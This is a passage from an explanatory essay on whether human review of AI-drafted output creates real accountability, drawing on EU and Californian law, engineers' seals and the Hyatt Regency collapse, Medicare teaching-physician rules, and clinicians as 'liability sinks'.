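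A regulator who doubts that anyone checked a particular article may therefore find no record of a check. The website's staffing description could still show how likely one was. If the policy lists one editor for 100 articles a day, she has four and a half minutes for each, which is rarely enough to check facts. Requiring a log entry for every article would create much more paperwork, and the entries might be as weak as evidence as the insurer's approval log.

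The exception also replaces information about a text's origin with information about who is responsible for it. Under the code, a label indicates where a text came from, not whether it is trustworthy, so a false article with a label complies with Article 50(4). Without the label, readers cannot tell whether a person wrote the article or merely checked it. They should still be able to find out who is responsible, because the Commission wants the contact details to be easy to find. However, a website can put those details in its terms and conditions and name a company instead of a person. A reader with a complaint then has someone to question, even if the review was poor.

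### Human involvement and the ban on automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them just as seriously. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

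The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation might escape the ban by having someone click "Approve". Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an article from a London barristers' chambers, describes the word as a long-standing concern. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close the loophole in guidelines finalised in 2018, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect organisations to record in their risk assessments how much a human is involved and at what stage.

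If the insurer operated in Europe, its employee would probably fail this test on a day when she opened no policies, because she has the authority to reject a letter but has not considered the relevant data. The refusal would then count as an automated decision, and the insurer would need one of the exceptions. If it relied on the contract exception, the customer could ask for a person to review the case again. That person would have a large advantage over the employee, because the customer would have told them which clause to look for.

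The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but refused to disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, because these were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

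In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that this finding made the score a decision. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, the credit agency, SCHUFA, would owe the loan applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The data protection lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling therefore placed the duties of Article 22 on the credit agency and not just on the lender. The judges left the German court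 to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

The ruling makes it harder for a system's developer to blame the customer who used it. If the insurer bought its recommendations to pay or refuse claims from an outside firm and almost always followed them, the firm might itself be making the decision. But a high rate of agreement does not prove that nobody checked, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 299 of the employee's 300 letters.

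### Competence, training and authority

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, or "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

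These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them that summer. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

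Article 26 does not mention time, unless "support" includes it. An employee can be competent, trained and formally entitled to reject any letter, and still have only 90 seconds to decide. Authority can also be hard to use. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that AI systems penalise the person who, under the Act, must be able to override them. She says the model determines what counts as normal correction from a user, who may have no remedy but to start over. She also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A deployer that counted only completed reviews would not have detected this use of AI.

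Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars, examined what it means for a law to name automation bias, a concept from psychology. They found that the Act puts most of the burden on providers, although a reviewer's reliance on a system depends on both its design and her working conditions. The provider of the insurance system could warn that drafts may contain errors, but it does not set the quota. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether the insurer showed its staff a training video, but can hardly tell whether the employee was aware of her bias while reviewing a particular draft, and awareness may not help her find a missing clause. They ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself, and suggest that the technical standards for the Act draw on research into how people work with AI and hold both providers and deployers to account.

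The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must "separately" verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, and the system's logs must record who they were. Two verifiers who each catch half of the false matches will together catch three-quarters if their mistakes are unrelated, but the second adds little if the same resemblance fools both.

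### Two Californian laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use software to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

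The Californian law is more demanding than a general requirement for "human review" because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. It also focuses review on refusals, where a mistake can leave a patient without care. But it sets no minimum time for a decision, and insurers had already faced accusations that their doctors signed denials in bulk. An older provision of the same statute may do as much for accountability. When a health plan refuses a request, its notice to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, though the insurance customer gets no such number.

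California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, covers police reports that officers write with AI, often from body-camera recordings. Each police agency must have a policy requiring these reports to disclose that AI helped write them and to carry the officer's signature, verifying that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". Unlike Article 50(4), the law requires the disclosure even after a careful review, so skimming the draft saves an officer some time but doesn't remove the label.

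The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. A defence lawyer who obtains the draft can compare it with the final version. If the draft named the wrong person as the driver and the report still does, she has good grounds to question the officer's review in court. An unchanged draft is weaker evidence of a careless review if it was accurate, because a careful officer would have left it alone too. SB 524 also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement until the officer signs the official report, which settles in advance the question of adoption that the court had to decide in *Transbay*.

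### Who is liable for an empty review

If someone signed off without examining anything, these laws mostly penalise the organisation:

| Law | Reviewer | Deploying organisation | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Not liable under this rule | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for the missing label | Not liable for the missing label |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not normally liable | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and possibly damages | Liable only if it makes the decision itself, as with SCHUFA's scores |
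| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not liable under the Act | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% if it chose unsuitable people or did not support them | The same maximum if the design prevented effective oversight |
| SB 1120 | Not liable under this provision | Penalties from the state regulator; for a health plan, a wilful violation is a crime | Not liable |
| SB 524 | Open to prosecution under an older law for a knowingly false report | No specific penalty | Not liable for the review |

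Where the table lists two maximum fines, the higher one generally applies. The table covers only these laws. A reviewer could also face discipline at work, and a professional could have to answer to a licensing body.

Under Article 26, nobody may be liable when a reviewer approves AI output without reading it. Suppose a bank assigns the checking of loan refusals to a trained employee with plenty of time and full authority to overrule the system, and she approves everything unread. The bank has assigned oversight to a suitable person, and the developer has built a system that she could have overseen. A regulator might argue that the bank should have noticed, because deployers must also monitor how the system operates, but that is a separate duty. The Act gives the rejected borrower no claim for damages. Even if nobody is liable, the borrower can complain to a regulator, and Article 86 entitles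 the borrower to an explanation from the bank of the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it.

Even before SB 524, California made it a crime for police officers to file a report containing a material statement they know to be false. An officer who signs an AI-drafted report without reading it may not know that a detail is wrong, but does know that the signature SB 524 requires falsely confirms a review. A prosecutor could try to base a case on that false confirmation, though a court might not consider it a material part of the report.

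Apart from the GDPR, none of these laws would apply to the burst-pipe letter, even if the insurer did business in both places. The letter is private correspondence, not published text. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not home insurance claims, and SB 1120 covers only medical care.

### Whether review rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human review can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do poorly. He also thought that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. When a tool fails, the agency and the vendor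 can blame the person assigned to oversee it.

A review requirement can make matters worse, even when the reviewer corrects some errors, if it persuades an agency to use a system it would otherwise have refused. For example, an agency might buy a system that wrongly rejects 10% of valid applications for benefits because it expects a caseworker to review every rejection and catch nine errors in ten, leaving 1%. If she catches only two in ten, 8% of valid applications are still wrongly rejected.

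One reply is that legislators can keep such rules but make organisations prove that the review works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an organisation can at least try to measure. The insurer could plant three wrong letters a day among the employee's 300 and stop any she approves before they go out. If she caught 30 of the 60 planted over 20 working days, the insurer could be fairly confident that her true catch rate was between about 37% and 63%. Without planted errors, it would have only about 20 real ones to judge her by, and would know only about those that someone had noticed.

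*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses why regulators may not get such evidence. Checklists are cheap, but regulators who rely on them can approve oversight that does not work. Proper tests are expensive and must account for the setting in which people oversee the system. Staff who expect planted errors may also read more carefully than usual, though an insurer could benefit from this by planting errors permanently. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after using a system for a long time. None of the laws in the table sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

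Green's own proposal is similar to this reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before they start using it. Testing reviewers meets only part of that demand. If a system's rules are unfair, a caseworker might catch every departure from them, and her excellent test results would make the system easier to defend.

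Some financial regulators would put less weight on the reviewer. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. Britain already requires banks and insurers to make named senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. Because the test is what she did to prevent the breach, she gains little by knowing less, unlike an executive charged under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Naming her does not catch wrong letters, but she would have to explain why she thought 90 seconds was enough.

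## The engineer's seal

American states have licensed engineers for more than a century, and a licensed engineer must put a personal seal on the final drawings of a building or bridge. The seal is usually a stamp with her name and licence number. Like a lawyer's signature under Rule 11, it carries a duty she cannot delegate. A lawyer can satisfy Rule 11 by checking a finished brief before signing it, but an engineer must normally have controlled the work while it was under way.

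### Responsible charge

Engineers call this control *responsible charge*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, writes a template for state legislatures. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. Under the companion NCEES's *Model Rules*, the seal certifies that the engineer did the work herself or had responsible charge of it. She can claim responsible charge only if she meets and documents four conditions:

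- The client made the request directly to her or her firm.
- She supervised the preparation of the documents and had input "prior to their completion".
- She reviewed the final documents.
- She had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

Sealing plans without this control is called plan stamping. In a typical case, an unlicensed designer finishes a set of plans and pays an engineer to stamp them. The rules forbid this even if the plans are sound, because the seal is a false statement about how they were made.

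Some states also describe what does not count as supervision. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* rule, an engineer has not supervised her subordinates' work if she gives their plans a "limited, cursory, or perfunctory review" instead of proper direction. She must also keep records showing that she supervised the work.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel was about a year old. The Missouri Court of Appeals described how the design went wrong in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), its decision on the engineers' appeal against losing their licences.

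The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways, and each walkway was attached to the rods separately. Havens Steel, which made the steelwork, ran into fabrication problems and proposed two sets of shorter rods instead. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

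Suppose each walkway put four tons on each rod. In the original design, the connection between the rod and the fourth-floor beam carried four tons, because the weight of the lower walkway went straight up the rod. After the change, the lower walkway hung from the beam, so that connection carried eight. The top of the rod carried eight tons in both designs, which may be why the change looked harmless. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, told a technician that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

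Federal investigators found that the connection as originally designed had only 60% of the capacity the city's building code required, and that the connection as built had 31%.

Duncan's firm, GCE, missed the problem repeatedly. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections, but his drawings made them look finished, and Havens assumed they were. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, sealed the drawings without reviewing the one showing these connections or making sure that someone else had.

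Havens then prepared shop drawings, which show in detail how to make each part, and sent them to GCE for approval. A technician there checked sizes and materials, and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. GCE's procedures called for a detailed check of connections like the one on the fourth floor, but Duncan did not review it, and the firm approved the drawings. When an architect asked him whether the new arrangement was safe, he said it was, without having done the necessary calculations.

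The engineers had another chance when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid GCE an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised that he would "personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the steel in the roof.

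### Whether an engineer may rely on others

Missouri's licensing board brought a complaint in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both engineers grossly negligent, which it defined as showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked their licences and the firm's, and the appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988.

The engineers argued that their profession customarily leaves the design of some steel connections to the fabricator. The court did not object to engineers delegating the work, but it held that the engineer remains responsible for whether the connection is strong enough, and that custom cannot override a statute. It also noted that Missouri exempted fabricators' employees from licensing. If an engineer could pass his responsibility to them, no licensed person would have it.

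Gillum also testified that he could not accept responsibility for what Havens employees drew because he "had no authority over these employees". Many philosophers would sympathise with this appeal to the control condition. The court replied that under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any of a project's plans is responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attaches a sealed statement listing the documents he disclaims. Gillum had attached none. He could therefore be disciplined for Duncan's failings as well as his own, because the purpose of discipline is to protect the public, not to punish.

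Gillum had more control than his testimony suggests. He could not direct Havens's staff, but his firm could have rejected their drawings, and it approved them. The statute would be harder to defend if it were applied to an engineer who never had the chance to see the shop drawings, although he too could have protected himself with a disclaimer.

The court added that the engineers could have been disciplined "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". The insurance employee who reads nothing is similarly at fault for the 299 correct letters, but no outside body can discipline her for them.

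Discipline is separate from liability for damages. *Duncan* decided only whether the engineers could keep their licences. But according to vLex's *Alternate Theories of Liability*, a guide to Missouri law, people suing engineers often cite the case to argue that a seal alone creates a duty to them.

### Engineering bodies on AI designs

Professional bodies agree that an engineer cannot blame the software. The American Society of Civil Engineers argues in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. PEGNL, which regulates engineers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, states in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that they cannot use software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

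They differ more on what the engineer has to do:

- In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI like any other software. Engineers should review the output to make sure it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles.
- In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board requires direct control of the work and oversight of all the data that goes into the AI. The engineer must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.
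- PEGNL expects engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers and to verify its output independently. They must record which version they used, what it did and how they checked it, and the regulator can examine those records if someone complains.
- In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed on a statement that NCEES had adopted in 2025. It calls for "independent checks" before anyone uses AI output, but Idaho has not made it law.

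North Carolina's test of reproducing the output is the most demanding. An engineer who asks AI for a type of structure she could not design herself would fail it. Taken literally, the test might also rule out a design that an AI system found by comparing a million alternatives, even if the engineer could prove with ordinary calculations that it was safe.

The most detailed discussion is a hypothetical case from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers. In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an experienced environmental engineer loses the help of a retired mentor. He uses AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. He checks the report thoroughly, comparing its key facts with journal articles, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds misaligned dimensions in the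 plans, which also lack safety features that local rules require.

The ethics board decided that the report had remained under the engineer's "direction and control", though it faulted him for uploading the client's confidential information and omitting technical citations. It found that he had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. The board compared AI to an intern, whose supervisor should set guidelines and constraints at the start and challenge the intern's recommendations. The board was less clear about disclosure. Its discussion described AI's contribution as "warranting disclosure", but it concluded that he had no obligation to tell the client unless their contract required it.

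NSPE also wants the standards of engineering licensure to apply to people who develop or deploy AI systems that directly affect public safety. This would make someone answerable for the tool as well as for each design, much as Missouri could have done by licensing the fabricator's staff.

Licensing boards may take time to agree on an approach. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, wrote in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators should expect inconsistent guidance. She suggested they ask whether AI was the right tool, and whether the engineer used it properly, supervised it and accepted full responsibility for the output.

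### Whether checking a finished design is enough

Suppose an AI system produces complete plans for a footbridge from a one-line request, and an engineer first sees them when they are finished. Whether she may check and then seal them depends on which rule applies.

NSPE says she cannot, because reviewing documents after their preparation, "without involvement in the design and development process", is not responsible charge. The *Model Rules* also require input before completion. One reason is that a finished drawing doesn't show which loads the designer assumed or whether anyone calculated a connection. Havens assumed Duncan's drawings were a completed design because they looked like one.

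California gives the other answer. Under *Responsible Charge* in the California Code of Regulations, it is enough that the engineer "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions before anyone carries them out. But she must be able to answer detailed questions from other qualified engineers about matters such as design criteria, methods of analysis and the choice of materials. To do this for the footbridge, she would probably have to work through the calculations herself, not just read the plans.

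The rules on taking over another engineer's project are a useful comparison. Under the *Model Rules*, a successor may seal someone else's design if she repeats all the professional services, including the calculations and the research into building codes, but she need not redo the drafting. The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As Their Own the Work* similarly requires her to document her calculations, site visits and research. If the footbridge would normally take 25 hours of engineering and 15 hours of drafting, AI could save her only the drafting hours.

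Utah's statute, as published on Counsel Stack, lets an engineer seal plans that another licensed professional partly prepared, after a "thorough review" of the portion she is responsible for. But an AI system has no licence, so no earlier professional has vouched for its work.

Checking a finished AI design can therefore count as responsible charge in California if the check is thorough enough, but probably not under NSPE's definition. The disagreement matters less if the engineer works with the system in stages. If she sets the loads and design criteria, rejects an early version and recalculates the critical parts of the final one, she has been involved throughout, even if she did none of the drawing herself. Early involvement is also safer, because people are more willing to change a sketch than a building under construction.

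### Applying the seal to the 300 letters

The seal has force because a named engineer is involved before the work is complete, can refuse to seal it, and can lose a personal licence. Very little of this applies to the insurance employee who approves 300 letters a day.

The insurer's employee has no licence to lose. The insurer can dismiss her, but it also set the quota and benefits from her speed. An engineer answers to a board outside her firm, which gives her a good argument when an employer asks her to hurry. A licence might help the employee in the same way. If the insurer kept the quota at 300, though, she would only have more to lose when a letter turned out to be wrong, and would shield the insurer from blame even more effectively.

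Final plans need an engineer's seal before they go to a client or a public agency, so her refusal has consequences. If someone overrules her judgment and endangers the public, the *Model Rules* also require her to notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. No rule gives similar force to the employee's decision to click "Reject."

The employee isn't involved in a letter until it is finished. The insurer could change this for refusals, where mistakes do the most damage. The employee would read the claim and the policy and choose the relevant clause, and the system would then write the letter. If 30 of the 300 letters are refusals and each takes six minutes, they take three hours. That leaves four and a half hours for the other 270, or one minute each, which is just enough to read them. The insurer could do this without hiring anyone or lowering the quota.

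For the letters, a named individual is the easiest thing to provide, since the employee's name can go at the bottom. But a name alone is weak evidence that the person did anything. NCEES (2026) describes fraudulent seals and documents as a growing issue, so the engineer named on a drawing may never have seen the drawing.

Gillum had a licence, a seal with his name on it, and the authority to reject the drawings, and he could have involved himself at any stage. This made it possible to hold him to account, but he still did not check the connection.

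### What disciplinary records can show

A disciplinary record can show in detail how a failure happened and what a board expects of engineers. The 442-page Hyatt findings are the reason we know about the technician's question and the check GCE never made. Records can also show that a board is willing to take away licences, which an engineer might remember when someone asks her to stamp a plan.

They are much less useful for measuring safety. Boards usually learn of a violation because someone complains, and few people complain about a building that hasn't failed. The Hyatt's third-floor walkway did not fall, but it had a "high probability" of failing during the building's life. If the other two had also held, the board might never have heard of any of them. The number of cases also depends on a board's resources. Alabama BELS (2026), the state's licensing board, relies on technical advisors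 to help decide whether a complaint has merit, and limits how many reviews each does in a year.

The totals also count paperwork violations alongside dangerous conduct. A PDHonline training text lists the most common violations reported in boards' newsletters, which include sealing work the engineer did not supervise, practising without a licence in the right state, and failing to sign or date documents properly. A state may have many cases because its engineers are careless or because its board enforces the rules more actively.

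A board could learn more by picking 200 sealed designs at random each year and having independent engineers recalculate the critical parts. If it also recorded which designs had used AI and how the engineer had supervised the work, it could compare error rates. Over time, it might find out whether engineers prevent more mistakes by being involved before a design is complete than by checking it carefully at the end.

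## The doctor's signature

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, does not normally pay doctors for approval alone. A senior doctor at a teaching hospital who signs for a trainee's work without taking part in it can therefore lose her fee, whereas an engineer who seals plans she had no part in can lose her licence.

### Why "Agree with above" was not enough

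Residents are doctors in specialist training who treat patients under the supervision of a *teaching physician*. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, a teaching physician can generally bill Medicare for a service involving a resident only if the physician was present during its key portion. A surgeon can leave while a resident opens or closes the patient, but not during the critical part of the operation.

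For years, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, used its manual to tell teaching physicians how to prove their part in examining a patient and planning the treatment. In CMS's *E/M Service Documentation Provided by Students (Manual Update)* (2018), one acceptable note read "I saw the patient with the resident and agree with the resident's findings". In another, a doctor who had examined the patient herself agreed with the resident "except the heart murmur is louder" and ordered a scan of the heart.

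CMS rejected a signature alone, as well as "Agree with above", "Seen and agree" and "Rounded, Reviewed, Agree", each followed by a signature. It also rejected "Patient seen and evaluated", which omits who saw the patient. CMS explained that nobody could tell from such notes whether the teaching physician had been present, evaluated the patient or had any involvement in the plan of care.

The rule exists mainly to save money. GAO's *Medicare* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that Medicare already pays teaching hospitals for part of the salaries of residents and their teachers. If a teaching physician also bills for a patient whom only the resident saw, Medicare may pay twice for the same work. In 1971 the auditors found that 67% of the claims they reviewed did not adequately document the teaching physician's presence, and in 1986 the figure was still 49%.

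Federal investigators then pursued the hospitals. The University of Pennsylvania agreed in 1995 to pay about $30 million without admitting wrongdoing, and three other institutions later paid more than $37 million between them. An audit of Dartmouth's medical center cost the institution about $1.7 million and found only $778 in overpayments. These figures reflect how often the paperwork fell short. They don't measure how often the doctor was absent, because a teaching physician who had spent an hour with the patient and then wrote "Agree with above" would also have failed the test.

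CMS's *Documentation of Evaluation and Management Services of Teaching Physicians* (2019) later dropped the sample wordings and allowed residents or nurses to record that the teaching physician was present. CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) still require the teaching physician to sign and date the entry. Some medical groups kept the old statements, according to CodingIntel's *CMS policy update*.

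The rules for medical students changed in the same direction. Until 2018, if a student documented a physical examination, the teaching physician had to write it up again. Now she may verify the student's text instead, but she must still perform or repeat the examination and make the medical decisions. CMS has therefore let other people do more of the writing without reducing the medical work it requires of the doctor.

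### AI that writes up the visit

An AI scribe does a job similar to the student's. It records and transcribes the doctor's conversation with the patient, then drafts a clinical note with the history, the findings and the plan. The doctor sees the draft in the patient's electronic record, can edit it, and signs. Her signature makes the note hers and supports the bill for the visit. If she ran the visit, she can compare the draft with what she remembers.

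The draft can still describe things that didn't happen. In November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo sued the hospital group Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI scribe to record his appointment without asking him. According to the complaint, his medical notes included a false statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented. The case is mainly about privacy, but if the allegations are true, whoever signed the note vouched for a conversation that never took place.

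Medicare's older safeguards don't help much against this. CMS allows a doctor to insert pre-written text into a note with a keyboard command, but the note must also describe what she did for that patient on that day. The requirement makes sense when specific details take effort to produce. A language model can fill a note with them without any effort from the doctor, and it could write "except the heart murmur is louder" about a heart nobody had listened to.

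The best evidence of a careless signature would be the recording and the first draft. Record systems usually keep the signed note and log later changes to it, but hospitals and their suppliers often delete the audio, and sometimes the draft, after days or weeks. They have good privacy reasons to do so, since patients tell doctors things they would not want on a server for ten years. But a patient who later disputes the note may have nothing to compare it with. Someone accused of a traffic offence in California may be better placed, because SB 524 requires the police to keep the AI's first draft of the report.

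### AI that reads the scan or answers the patient

With an X-ray, the medical work is the reading. Under CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), if a resident prepares and signs a report on a scan, the teaching physician must state that she personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation. Medicare does not pay her if she "only countersigns". *PATH is Still a High-Risk Compliance Area* (2021), a compliance newsletter, describes a settlement with a practice that had allegedly billed for radiology reports residents had prepared without proper review.

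The same manual contains a presumption that could mislead when AI drafts the report. If the teaching physician's signature is the only one on a report, Medicare assumes that she interpreted the scan herself. When a resident's name is also on the report, readers have reason to ask what the senior doctor added. An AI system does not sign, so if a radiologist approves its draft without opening the image, the report looks exactly like her own work. The viewing software's log of which images she opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than her signature.

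Replies to patients most resemble the insurance letters. A patient writes through the hospital's website, and software drafts an answer from the message and parts of the medical record. The doctor can send the draft, edit it or write her own. If she hasn't seen the patient recently, she has only the patient's message to check the draft against unless she opens the record.

California's AB 3030 has regulated these messages since January 2025. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, it must disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act also lets human review replace disclosure. AB 3030 doesn't specify how careful the reading must be.

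### How much work one doctor can supervise

Medicare lets a teaching physician oversee two overlapping operations if their critical parts do not happen at the same time. If she oversees a third, Medicare no longer treats her work as a service to any individual patient and does not pay her fee. Under Medicare's rules, an anaesthetist who directs other staff can be responsible for at most four patients at once and must personally take part in the most demanding stages.

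Some primary care centres have an exception that lets residents see patients alone for simpler visits. The exception comes with conditions:

- Each resident must have completed at least six months of training.
- The teaching physician may supervise no more than four residents at a time.
- She must be immediately available and have no other duties.
- She must review each patient's history, examination, diagnosis and tests during the visit or immediately after it.

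If each of the four residents sees a patient every 20 minutes, the supervising doctor has 12 visits an hour to review, or five minutes for each. That is more than three times as long as the insurance employee has for a letter, and the resident is in the building to answer questions.

None of these limits covers AI drafts. A hospital could reasonably ask a doctor to approve many notes from visits she conducted herself, because she already knows what happened. If the AI produced the medical interpretation, as in a drafted scan report, the primary care exception is a better model. A hospital that followed it would cap the number of reports a radiologist could approve per hour and require her to open every image. These rules would reduce the time the software saves.

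### Who is liable for a signed draft

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The AI scribe writes "no known drug allergies", and the doctor signs the note without reading it. Three weeks later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

In both America and England, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that a doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent one and that this caused the injury. The signature does not settle either point. But the doctor who signed would probably lose, because the patient had told her the truth and she could have caught the mistake by glancing at the allergy line. The colleague could argue that he was entitled to trust a signed note, although a careful doctor would have asked about allergies again. The hospital would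 normally have to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs.

The patient's position is weaker if nobody could have noticed the error. Suppose an AI system underestimates her risk of a heart attack because its training data included few women of her age, and a competent doctor had no reason to doubt the result. The doctor was not negligent, so the patient would have to sue the developer, or the hospital for choosing the system. An American developer might reply that it had a duty to warn the doctor, not the patient. Courts developed this defence, called the learned intermediary doctrine, for drug companies.

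An insurer or employer usually pays the damages, but being named still matters for the doctor. American insurers must report a malpractice payment made for a named doctor to a national database, which hospitals check before letting her practise there.

Professional discipline is separate. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance that holds a doctor responsible for how she uses AI and accountable for resulting harm. She should be able to give her reasons for following a system's recommendation, and should document her reasons for departing from it. Following the system without a reason of her own may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. Individual boards do not have to adopt the guidance. The guidance is close to Ye's view that people own a judgment only if they can defend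 it, and like the Missouri court after the Hyatt disaster, it does not make fault depend on someone getting hurt.

Few courts, if any, seem to have decided whether a doctor is liable for signing a wrong AI draft, so the outcome of the allergy case is a prediction from ordinary negligence law. The prediction is fairly safe because doctors have been signing notes typed by other people for decades.

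### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that English law puts too much of the risk on the doctor. A *liability sink* is a clinician who absorbs the liability for an AI system's recommendations while having little say in how the system reaches them. The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but mainly concerns whom a patient can successfully sue.

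Their example is a system that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. NHS England guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision, so the doctor must either accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own assessment. If she accepts it and the patient comes to harm, she is the easiest person to sue.

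Lawton and colleagues give several reasons why the developer is harder to sue than the doctor. A claim under England's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, requires proof of a defect, which may take expensive experts if nobody understands how the system works. The Act does not seem to cover software supplied without hardware. Its test for a defect applies to the product as it was when supplied, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. The developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and her employer can afford to pay. She could try to recover some of the money from the developer, but she would face the same obstacles, and perhaps a contract that excludes such claims.

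Even if the hospital pays, "sink" is arguably not an exaggeration, because the hospital's liability for an employee depends on a finding that the employee was at fault. Lawton and colleagues also stress that clinicians often feel responsible for accidents even when the organisation was to blame, and that some suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. In the article's declaration of interests, Lawton, who leads on clinical AI for a hospital trust in Bradford, described himself as "a potential liability sink".

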